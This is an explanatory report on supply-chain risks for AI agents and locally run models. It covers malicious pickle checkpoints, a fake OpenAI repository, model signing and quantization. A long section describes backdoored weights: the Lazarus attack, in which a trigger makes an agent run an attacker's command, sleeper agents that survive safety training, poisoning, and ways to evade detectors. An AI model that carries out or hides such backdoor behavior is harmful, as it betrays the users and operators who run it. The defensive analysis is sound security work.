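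Playwright's browser download has been easier to check since version 1.57, when Microsoft switched from its earlier Chromium builds to Chrome for Testing, a version of Chrome that Google builds for automation. Microsoft made the same switch for Linux computers with ARM processors in 1.63. Google publishes these builds at a public address, sorted by version number, and a script in one of Google's projects downloads them from that address. A user can fetch the same version from Google, unpack it, and compare the hash of its main program with the hash of the one in Playwright's copy. The two should match. A match shows that the download server delivered what Google published, but not that Google built it from the public source code.

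Few people will repeat that comparison on every machine. A team can instead do it once, put the browser into a container image and pin the image by its hash, but the team then has to rebuild the image for every browser fix.

If the running browser's command line contains `--no-sandbox`, the sandbox is off. In Playwright, it is safest to set the launch option `chromium_sandbox` to true and run the browser under an ordinary account. If the browser then fails to start in a container, the operator should try changing the container's settings before disabling the sandbox.

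The operator has to check the control port while the agent is running, because the configuration file may not show a default like PraisonAI's. On Linux, the command `ss -ltnp` lists the ports on which programs accept connections. If the local address listed for the browser or its bridge begins with 127.0.0.1, only programs on the same machine can connect; if it begins with 0.0.0.0 or an asterisk, other computers can connect too, unless a firewall blocks them. If the agent runs in a container, the operator also has to check which of the container's ports can be reached from outside it.

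## Model files: code that runs on loading and uncertain origin

An operator who runs the agent's model locally has to download its weights as well as a browser. Operators usually get the weights from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Like any other download from the internet, the file may run an attacker's code when opened, and it may not come from the publisher the operator has in mind.

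### What comes with the numbers

A checkpoint usually arrives as a folder, and the weights are only one part of it.

| Part | Purpose | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers themselves | Change the model's behavior or, in some formats, run code when the file is opened |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure, so that software can arrange the numbers | Direct the loading software to Python code in another repository |
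| Tokenizer | Splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number | Change the text that the model receives or produces |
| Chat template | Combines instructions, messages and answers into one text for the model | Add a hidden instruction to every request |
| Python code, in some checkpoints | Supports model designs that the common libraries don't yet include | Run anything the user's account may run |

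Hugging Face's library runs Python code from a model's folder only if the user sets `trust_remote_code`, but it uses the chat template without that permission. The GGUF format, popular for running models on personal computers, stores the weights, tokenizer and chat template in one file.

### How opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle, the Python format behind the flaw in web-ui's settings files, stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, which can include loading a function by name and calling it. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has long used pickle for its checkpoints. The harmful column below follows an example in *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), but the command is invented.

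| Instruction | Harmless checkpoint | Harmful file |
|---|---|---|
| Load a function | PyTorch's function for rebuilding a block of numbers | `posix.system`, which runs a command on the computer |
| Supply its arguments | The size of the block and the position of its numbers | A command that sends the user's passwords to a server |
| Call the function | The program gets a block of numbers | The attacker gets the passwords |

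Both files use the format as its designers intended, so the format itself can't tell them apart.

Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. The file starts with a header that lists the name, size, number type and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, which the loading program only copies into memory. A bug in that program could still be a vulnerability, but the file cannot specify a function to run. The format protects only the weights file, so a script in the same folder can still be harmful.

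### Two models that the scanner missed

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two Hugging Face repositories with malicious PyTorch files that the site had not marked as unsafe. The files opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's computer.

Hugging Face scanned pickle files with Picklescan, which searches for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Picklescan probably missed these files because the uploader had compressed them with 7z instead of ZIP, PyTorch's usual format. The pickle data was also broken shortly after the malicious instructions. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before searching it, but Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious ones would run before Python reached the break.

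In a test, ReversingLabs made a pickle file that writes a short text file when loaded, then inserted one stray byte just before the end of the pickle file. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error, but only after writing the text file.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. There may have been no victims, because the models looked like a trial run and PyTorch's normal loading function could not open 7z files. The weakness in the scanner was more serious than the two models, since anyone could have exploited it with a file that PyTorch could load.

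### A safe loading option that could still run code

Developers who need to open pickle checkpoints can set PyTorch's `weights_only` option, which limits the file to a list of permitted functions. PyTorch's documentation described this as safe. According to the advisory text in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou found that a file could still run commands with the option on.

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it and made `weights_only` the default. There is no count of affected users, but anyone who opened a stranger's checkpoint with an older version was exposed, even if they had followed the documentation. An auditor who found `weights_only=True` in an agent's code would have had good reason to approve it. Docker Scout lists an estimated chance of about 0.2% that attackers will use the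 flaw within 30 days, so the severity rating reflects the possible damage more than the likelihood of an attack.

### A fake OpenAI model

In 2026, attackers spread malware through a Hugging Face repository without needing an unsafe file format. On 7 May, the AI security company HiddenLayer found the repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, among the most popular on the site. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository imitated OpenAI's real Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. It included a script, `loader.py`, that downloaded and ran a password stealer on Windows computers. Hugging Face removed the repository.

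Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the repository displayed 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", so they don't measure how many people were harmed. The case does show that an attacker can fake popularity, which many users treat as a sign of quality.

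A victim had to run the script, as recommended in the repository's files. Neither storing the weights as safetensors nor scanning only pickle data would have helped.

### How common pickle is and how well scanners work

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%). OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM published some of these files, and the most popular had 7.2 million monthly downloads. The sample excluded older repositories, where pickle is probably more common.

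Hugging Face had scanned 8,859 of the 9,544 files and labeled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found all of them harmless. Most were YOLO image-recognition models, which use a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use. The researchers did not inspect the other scanned files, some of which may be malicious. But users will probably learn to ignore the caution label because it appears on about a third of the scanned files.

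Two studies measured false alarms more systematically. Qin and colleagues used mostly real files, while Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay built artificial ones covering 70 malicious and 65 harmless cases (*Beyond F1*, 2026).

| Scanner | Harmless files flagged, Qin and colleagues | Cases with a verdict, Lan and colleagues | Harmless cases flagged, among those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
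| PickleScan | 25.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelScan | 4.2% | 67 of 135 | 0 of 45 |
| Fickling | 99.6% | 110 of 135 | 50 of 50 |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | 135 of 135 | 60 of 65 |

Every verdict ModelScan gave in the eBay test was correct, but it gave none on 48 of the 70 malicious cases. A team that accepted any file with no reported threat would have accepted those 48. ModelAudit detected all 70 but also flagged nearly every harmless case, so someone would have had to check almost everything by hand. Lan and colleagues point out that such warnings can be useful, since the harmless files did contain constructs that can run code. Their files were artificial, so these rates do not predict results on ordinary downloads.

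Scanners can also fail to find the dangerous part of a file. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling could not scan any of seven example files whose pickle data was packaged in ways machine-learning software can open. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar gap on Hugging Face, which labeled two attack files in the Skops format "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported that format.

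Qin and colleagues propose a scanner, DITTO, that uses the normal software to locate the pickle data, then works through the instructions without executing the risky ones. A language model classifies whether the remaining steps look like an attack. In a test on 1,051 files, DITTO detected every malicious file and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. These results are promising, but the researchers assembled the test set themselves, and an attacker might add text to a file to make the language model misclassify it. Until scanners are more reliable, it is safer to open an unknown pickle file only in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords, as Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* recommends for models a team has not yet verified.

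Warnings also have little effect on which models developers use. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that 3,757 (22.1%) of 16,977 models flagged by a public database were named in open-source code. Given the false-alarm rates above, many of these models may be harmless. The coding habits are a clearer cause for concern, because none of the recurring patterns the study found in how 817 projects used flagged models included a check of where the model came from.

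### Names that someone else can take over

Programs usually request a model by the name of the account and the name of the model. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* describes what can go wrong when an account disappears. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An invented example shows the less obvious version of the attack:

1. Maria publishes a model as `maria-lab/form-filler`, and an agent project downloads it by that name.
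2. She transfers the model to her company's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so the project keeps working.
3. She deletes the account `maria-lab`.
4. A stranger registers `maria-lab` and uploads a malicious model called `form-filler`. The redirect stops, and the project downloads the stranger's model.

If Maria had deleted the model instead of transferring it, downloads would have failed until the stranger took the name, and those failures might have alerted someone. SC Media notes that the redirect removes this warning. The weakness resembles the one Bloom found in npm, where a new owner could also claim a name that the registry trusted.

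The researchers registered some abandoned names and showed that they could deliver code this way. They also found models with abandoned names in the catalogs of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models in the cloud. According to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, the demonstration gave the researchers access to the underlying cloud infrastructure, and thousands of open-source repositories are vulnerable to the same attack. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warns that it still threatens anyone who downloads models by name alone.

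Pinning the download to one commit prevents the substitution. Hugging Face identifies each commit by a hash that depends on the files in it. If the project in the example had requested `maria-lab/form-filler` at Maria's commit, step 4 would have caused an error, because the stranger's repository has no such commit. Even if the stranger had copied Maria's repository with its history, the pinned commit would contain her original files.

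The pin has to be the full commit identifier, because a branch or tag can later point to a different commit, as happened with Trivy's tags. If the configuration refers to Python code in another repository, that code needs its own pin. A pinned download still fails if the original disappears, so OODA Loop relays advice to keep a copy in a trusted place.

### Signing a model

A commit identifier fixes the files but doesn't prove who published them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a specification for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a method that treats the whole folder as one unit:

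1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file, including the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It writes the hashes into a list.
3. It signs the list and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
4. The user's program hashes the downloaded files, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher.
5. The user loads the model only if everything matches.

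Suppose an attacker adds one sentence to the chat template and leaves the weights alone. The template's hash no longer matches the one in the signed list of hashes, so the check fails. If the attacker updates the list to match, the signature check fails instead. The user has to run both checks before loading the model, because a malicious pickle file runs its code during loading.

Publishers can sign models with a permanent key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service ties a certificate to the identity of a developer or an automated job, and that the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature, so a company can notice if an employee secretly signs a model in its name. Users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

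A few large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalog, NGC, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

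The OpenSSF specification for signing models protects users only if the publisher signs the model and their own software checks the signature. Unit 42 overlooked this specification when it wrote in 2026 that models have no standardized signing or integrity checks, but its description is close to the experience of most people who download models.

As with LiteLLM's container images, the check is only as trustworthy as the source of the key. In NVIDIA's instructions, the model, signature and certificate all come from NVIDIA, so a certificate saved earlier is safer. The verification tool is a PyPI package, and NVIDIA recommends checking its hash. IBM's instructions require the user to name the expected signer, in this case an IBM address. Naming the signer matters because the people behind a fake such as Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have given it a valid signature under their own identity.

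### Quantized, fine-tuned and merged copies

Many people never run the files that the original publisher released. Browser Use's 60-gigabyte checkpoint, for example, is too large for most graphics cards. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each number less precisely. At four bits per number, this one would need about 15 gigabytes plus some overhead.

The basic method of quantization divides the weights into blocks and stores each block as small whole numbers with a shared scale. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.31 and −0.58 become 3 and −6, which the software reads as 0.3 and −0.6. The model usually works almost as well, but the file has changed, so its hash no longer matches the original signature.

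Whoever made the smaller copy can sign it, but the signature proves only that they released it. They could have altered the model before signing it. To confirm that the copy came from the original, someone else has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 popular GGUF repositories and found that none of the publishers disclosed enough to do this. The original weights and other necessary data were available for 148 of the repositories, but no publisher recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler and its settings. The GGUF format has no field for this information.

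The environment matters because the program rounds numbers as it searches for the best scale. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once, while others round twice. This small difference can change the chosen scale and therefore the file.

Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the common four-bit format they tested. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision of each part, seven of the eight files matched on an x86 processor, but only five on an ARM processor. They also found one compiler setting that gave the same results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers could therefore make quantized copies checkable by using that setting and recording the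 other details needed to recreate each file.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, is much harder to check. A verifier would need the same data, software and often the same type of hardware, and even then small rounding differences could accumulate into different weights. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. Someone could repeat this simple arithmetic, but only with the exact recipe and a verified copy of every model used. An attacker can name any base model on a model page, so the name alone doesn't prove where the weights came from.

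### What a valid signature leaves open

If a model is in a safe format and has a valid signature from the expected publisher, the user knows who released the weights and that nobody has changed them since, but not how the model will behave. A publisher who unknowingly trained the model on data altered by an attacker would still sign it, and it would pass every check in this section. Repeating the quantization would not help either, because an exact copy would reproduce any flaw in the original. Google (2025) calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights" and presents signing as a first step toward trusting them.

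## Altered weights: hidden behavior that no code review can show

A checkpoint with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor. In *Lazare, veni foras*, published in November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe an attack they call Lazarus. They altered fewer than ten neurons in a model that runs commands on a computer. The model then issued a command of their choice when a certain piece of text, the trigger, appeared during its work.

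Neurons are small units of calculation inside a model. Each responds to certain patterns in the text so far and makes some next words more likely. A model with 8 billion weights can have more than 12,000 neurons in one layer.

### What the attacker can and cannot change

The attacker in the study can change a checkpoint before someone installs it, but can't tamper with the user's software, the model's instructions or the machine it runs on. The attacker could be a stranger who uploads a quantized or fine-tuned copy of a popular model, or an employee who can write to a company's model files before release.

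The attacker chooses the trigger and the command in advance. The trigger can be part of the user's request, such as the name of a company's code repository, or it can appear later, such as the name of a server in a program's output. An attacker can therefore target one company while everyone else's agents work normally. In the researchers' opening example, the trigger is the date 1 January 2027.

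A short command is enough, because it can download a longer program from the attacker's server and run it. The damage then depends on what the agent's account has permission to do.

Prompt injection also makes an agent act for someone else, but the attacker has to get instructions into the text the model reads. With an altered checkpoint, a harmless word can trigger the behavior, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions won't detect the trigger.

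### How well it worked

The table shows the results for triggers that appeared while the agent was working.

| Model | Neurons changed | Training examples | Command issued when the trigger was present | Command issued without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | None observed |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | None observed |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | None observed |
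| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | None observed |

Only 7 of the 23 examples contained the trigger. The paper's summary calls Qwen3.6-27B "equally vulnerable", which seems inconsistent with its 51.0% success rate. But that rate is still a serious risk for a victim whose agent meets the trigger often. If each occurrence were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.49^5, or about 97%.

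To measure these percentages, the researchers gave the model the text of a recorded session and checked whether its predicted next words contained the command. They also let the altered Nemotron model write freely for up to two responses, and the command appeared in about 99% of the triggered sessions. In tests of one of the two triggers, the command also appeared in about 3 of the 2,169 sessions without a trigger (0.14%), which an owner who logged every command might notice.

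An agent's software runs a command only if the model writes it in the exact format that the software expects. To test this, the researchers made a larger alteration, of 60 neurons, and tried it with three agent programs. The model wrote the complete command correctly in 26% of triggered sessions with one program, 75% with another and 40% with a third, whose format was not in the training examples. An attacker who doesn't know which agent program the victim uses will therefore fail more often.

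All these tests used terminal agents. A browser agent needs different commands, but the paper lists opening a web address as one possible command. Browser Use 1.0.8 runs Python code that its model writes, so an altered model could do at least as much through it as through a terminal.

### Why ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the change

Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with two altered versions on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On the 2026 AIME problems, the original answered 65.8% correctly and the altered versions 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, the original solved 41 of 88 tasks and each altered version solved 37.

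When each model gets one attempt per task, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four tasks. A user who downloads only the altered version also has no score for the original model from the same setup to compare it with.

The more basic reason is that the benchmark questions did not contain the trigger. A tester could try to guess it, but a small model's vocabulary may contain 49,152 tokens, the pieces into which it splits text. That allows about 2.4 billion sequences of two tokens and 119 trillion of three. Most of these are nonsense that no attacker would choose, but there are still far too many sensible phrases to test.

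### Backdoors planted through training data

Lazarus changes a finished model directly. Most earlier research used data poisoning, which plants a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behavior.

The best-known study, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), trained models with backdoors and then applied the usual safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behavior survived, even after training designed to provoke and correct bad behavior. In some cases, that training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer than it was. The study did not estimate how often people plant such backdoors.

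*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, while 100 were not. The study trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text.

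The backdoor in that experiment only made the model write gibberish after the trigger, which is very different from making an agent steal passwords. The researchers also planted a second backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened that one. Later training may remove some backdoors and leave others intact, and an operator can't tell in advance which kind a checkpoint has.

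*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies more directly to agents. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, poisoned documents in the first stage of training can plant backdoors that make an agent execute commands, and these backdoors survive later training on clean data.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments for browser agents. They used WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and τ-Bench, which tests agents that call tools for customers. After training on a small number of poisoned examples, the agents sent confidential user information to an outside server in over 80% of triggered tasks, but still did their normal work about as well as before.

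One version of the attack needed no access to the training data. Developers often let a strong model browse the web and then train a cheaper model on recordings of what it did. The researchers hid instructions in some of the pages. The strong model followed them, and the cheaper model learned the bad behavior from the recordings. In the WebArena test, this poisoned 1,242 of about 54,000 recorded steps. A prompt injection that would normally harm one session permanently changed a model. Four guardrail models, which check an agent's inputs or actions for danger, failed to stop the attacks.

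### The theorem that some backdoors cannot be detected

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can escape any efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The paper has two main results, and reports of "the theorem" often mix them up.

The first concerns testers who can use a model but cannot see its weights. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants; otherwise, it answers normally. Finding an input that passes the check without the secret key would amount to forging a signature. The proof therefore needs only the standard assumption behind digital signatures, and it covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories).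 Someone who opens the model could still find the added check.

The second result holds even against a tester who sees all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Telling these numbers from untampered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider too hard, such as one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). But the proof covers only two kinds of simple network, both with one hidden layer and a first layer that stays random.

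Later researchers have extended the second result in different directions.

| Work | Models it covers | Why it does not settle the matter for today's language models |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Networks with one hidden layer | Language models have many layers and train all of them |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024 | Deep networks and language models | The honest publisher must also scramble the model with a method far too slow for practical use |
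| Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | Many deep networks | The first layer must stay random, and the others must never greatly stretch or shrink differences |

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) call their construction in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* purely theoretical. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe backdoors that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect by comparing the weights with those of models without backdoors. These backdoors make two different inputs produce nearly the same output, but that is not the same as making an agent run a command. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend the idea to modern networks, but states that the proofs from 2022 cannot be applied there directly and offers a conjecture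 instead.

Nobody has proved that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable to someone who has the weights. The first result is still a good reason not to rely on behavioral tests alone, because its idea does not depend on the model's internals. Lazarus has no proof that it is undetectable, and its inventors could often detect it.

### Comparing a checkpoint with its base model

Comparing hashes works only for exact copies of an official release. For fine-tuned and quantized copies, Zeng and colleagues advise model-sharing sites to compare the weights with those of the base model the uploader names. Their attack makes large changes to a few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly.

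Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a comparison of this kind to look for the trigger itself, without running the suspect model. It worked like this:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
2. Measure how strongly these changes respond to each token in the vocabulary.
3. Do the same for a few clean fine-tuned copies of the same base model, to learn what is normal.
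4. Pick the token whose score in the suspect is furthest above normal.

Step 3 is essential because the raw scores of two unrelated clean copies were very similar. In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The theorems concern attackers who construct the weights directly, so this result does not contradict them. The attackers in Khilar's tests trained the model on poisoned examples, which may leave more traces.

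The results come from one independent researcher and from models with well under a billion weights. Khilar also cites a conclusion from TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoors, that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large, complex models. Finding the trigger did not remove the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

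Any such comparison also assumes that the base model is clean. If an employee had put a backdoor in the official release, the copy would contain it too, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

### Inspecting the weights without a reference

Defenders often have no trustworthy base model to compare with a suspect checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues therefore had AI agents develop a detector that needs only the checkpoint itself. It takes five measurements of how much neurons' weights stand out from those of their neighbors and combines them into one probability that the checkpoint was altered. On 66 checkpoints held out of its training, it flagged 32 of the 35 altered ones (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

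They also asked two AI models to examine each checkpoint for up to two hours.

| Auditor | Altered checkpoints judged altered | Altered checkpoints judged clean | Clean checkpoints judged altered | Clean checkpoints judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor gave no verdict. GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on 99% of the clean checkpoints, so it was useful for flagging altered models but never cleared a model. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean checkpoints but also 47 of the 114 altered ones.

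Other scanners also raise false alarms. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner that works without a reference model labeled clean checkpoints "suspicious" because of unexplained anomalies. *TokenScanner* (2026), which examines small add-ons for image-generating models, not language models, detected 96.6% of the add-ons with backdoors but also flagged 11.0% of the clean ones.

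### What an alarm means

The effect of a 9.7% false-positive rate depends on how common altered checkpoints are. Suppose a model-sharing site scans 10,000 checkpoints with Zeng and colleagues' detector, and assume for this example that one in 1,000 is altered.

| | Altered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 969 | 978 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,021 | 9,022 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

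Only 9 of the 978 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general, the share of real alarms is

(p × 0.914) / (p × 0.914 + (1 − p) × 0.097),

where p is the share of altered checkpoints. If someone already has good reason to suspect a particular checkpoint and puts p at 50%, an alarm raises the probability to about 90%. The detector is therefore much more useful for investigating a suspect than for screening a whole site.

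The false-positive rate is uncertain because it is based on only 31 checkpoints, 3 of which were false positives. The true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%. Even at 2%, fewer than 1 in 20 alarms in the example would be real.

Having GPT-6 Astra check the 978 flagged checkpoints would help. If its errors were independent of the detector's, about 16 checkpoints would remain flagged, and 7 of those would really be altered. Independence is doubtful because both examine the same weights, and an odd but harmless neuron could mislead both. The 1.0% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints.

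A checkpoint that passes the scan is less likely to have been altered. In the example, the probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But this applies only to the kind of alteration the detector is designed to find.

### Attackers who know the detector

The altered checkpoints used to train and test the detector were all made with Lazarus from the same three base models. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation and say the detector still needs to be tested on other kinds of alteration. The 91.4% detection rate therefore applies to an attacker who uses the published method and makes no effort to hide.

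In Khilar's experiments, the detection method failed on all eight models when the attacker included the detector's own measurement in the training and penalized anything that would raise it. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models answered normal questions as accurately as before. A trace of the trigger remained in parts of the weights, so a better detector might find it, but an attacker could then train against that detector too.

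The same trick may not work equally well on the Microsoft detector, which measures different things. But attackers can download a published detector and test their checkpoint on it before uploading. A site could keep its detector secret, but that helps only until attackers have seen enough accepted and rejected checkpoints to work out how to evade it.

### Searching for triggers and watching the model at work

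Other methods run the model instead of reading its weights. Models tend to memorize unusual training examples, so Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* has the model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that always produce the same output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

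The scanner is weaker when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's basic idea on a model whose backdoor reacted to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger. The scanner may also be less effective against Lazarus, because a directly edited model hasn't had the kind of training that would make it memorize the trigger.

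Detecting a backdoor when it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a method for recognizing inputs that activate a backdoor, with almost perfect results on three types of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Such a monitor has to run alongside the agent and judge every step. Since an agent may take thousands of steps without meeting a trigger, here too even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false.

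### Is this more than a laboratory attack?

Researchers made all the altered models described above, and most never left the laboratory. One exception was PoisonGPT, which the company Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023 as a demonstration. The company had edited a public model to state a particular falsehood, and the edited model still scored normally on standard benchmarks. The upload showed that attackers could distribute altered models through a public repository.

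The known losses in this field came from ordinary code rather than altered weights. The attackers behind the LiteLLM and agent-framework releases used Python to steal passwords and access keys. An attacker who can persuade people to download a model doesn't need to alter its weights if they will also run a script from the same folder, as the fake OpenAI repository asked them to. An organization with limited time should protect its credentials and pin its packages before it worries about altered weights.

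The objection is weaker as a reason to ignore the problem. An attacker who steals the credential for publishing under a trusted model's name can use it to replace the model's weights. Safe file formats and package checks also make simpler attacks harder, which makes weights a more attractive target. Victims of an altered checkpoint might not know the cause, since they would see that their agent had run a strange command once and would probably blame prompt injection.

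The attack also takes less money and computing power than it used to, as the 23 training examples show. A lack of either won't stop people who want to try it, though this doesn't indicate how many will.

### Limiting what an altered model can do

Since nobody can fully verify the weights, operators have to limit what the model's output can do. Zeng and colleagues recommend restricting the agent's permissions, logging its actions and requiring approval for important ones. They point out that popular agent programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent give the model command-line, network and credential access by default, so a triggered command gives the attacker roughly the same control as logging in as the user.

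An agent that books driving tests with a locally run model needs the user's login for the booking site, but it doesn't need a key for a paid model service, SSH keys or access to the user's email. If it runs in a container that holds only what it needs, a triggered command can't steal the rest.

The operator can also block all outgoing connections except those to the booking site, so a command that tries to download a program from the attacker's server fails. The block has to be in the network settings outside the agent, because Browser Use's own list of allowed domains is not a sandbox.

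Boisvert and colleagues note that even if an operator restricts the network, a backdoor could still delete data, change permissions, take over an account or send sensitive content through an approved service. The booking agent could cancel the appointment or change the email address on the account through the permitted site. A person should have to approve these actions.

The person approving an action should see the actual command or form, not the model's description of it, since an altered model could write a misleading description. Approval works best for a few rare actions, because someone who has to confirm every click will soon stop reading the requests.

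Logs can reveal the first theft and may help identify the backdoor, but they don't prevent that theft. If the operator records the full text the model received before each action, an investigator can feed it to the model again, remove pieces one at a time and see when the strange command disappears. The logs need to be on a machine the agent can't write to, or a triggered command could erase them.

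These limits are much harder to apply to an agent that researches arbitrary questions, because it has to open websites that nobody can list in advance. The operator can instead split the work between one agent that searches the open web without credentials and another that has the credentials but can reach only a few sites. The second agent should receive only simple data from the first, such as a date or a price, because longer text could contain a trigger or a prompt injection.

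## Three responses compared: a code flaw, a harmful release and a weakness in weights

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the harm from a bad component, but someone still has to find the fault, fix it and warn the people who have it installed. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the established process for this, worked fairly well for the flaw in Browser Use's domain check but did not suit the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026. For Lazarus, the attack that alters a few neurons in a model, researchers could follow only part of the process because there was no fix to release.

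### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Open-source components have no common owner, so each step depends on whoever is able and willing to take it.

| Step | Who does it | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder | The maintainers learn of the flaw from a public post or an attack |
| Confirmation | The maintainers | The finder can set a deadline and then publish |
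| Severity rating | The finder, the maintainers and the databases, often separately | Users don't know how urgent the flaw is |
| CVE identifier | A numbering authority, such as GitHub or MITRE | Databases can't easily tell that they mean the same flaw |
| Fix | The maintainers, or a contributor whose change they accept | Users have to work around the flaw or stop using the component |
| Advisory | The maintainers, whose text the databases then copy | Users see a new version but no reason to hurry |
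| Release | The maintainers, through a package registry | The fix stays in the repository, and ordinary installations don't get it |
| Adoption | Dependent projects and the people who run them | The old version keeps running |

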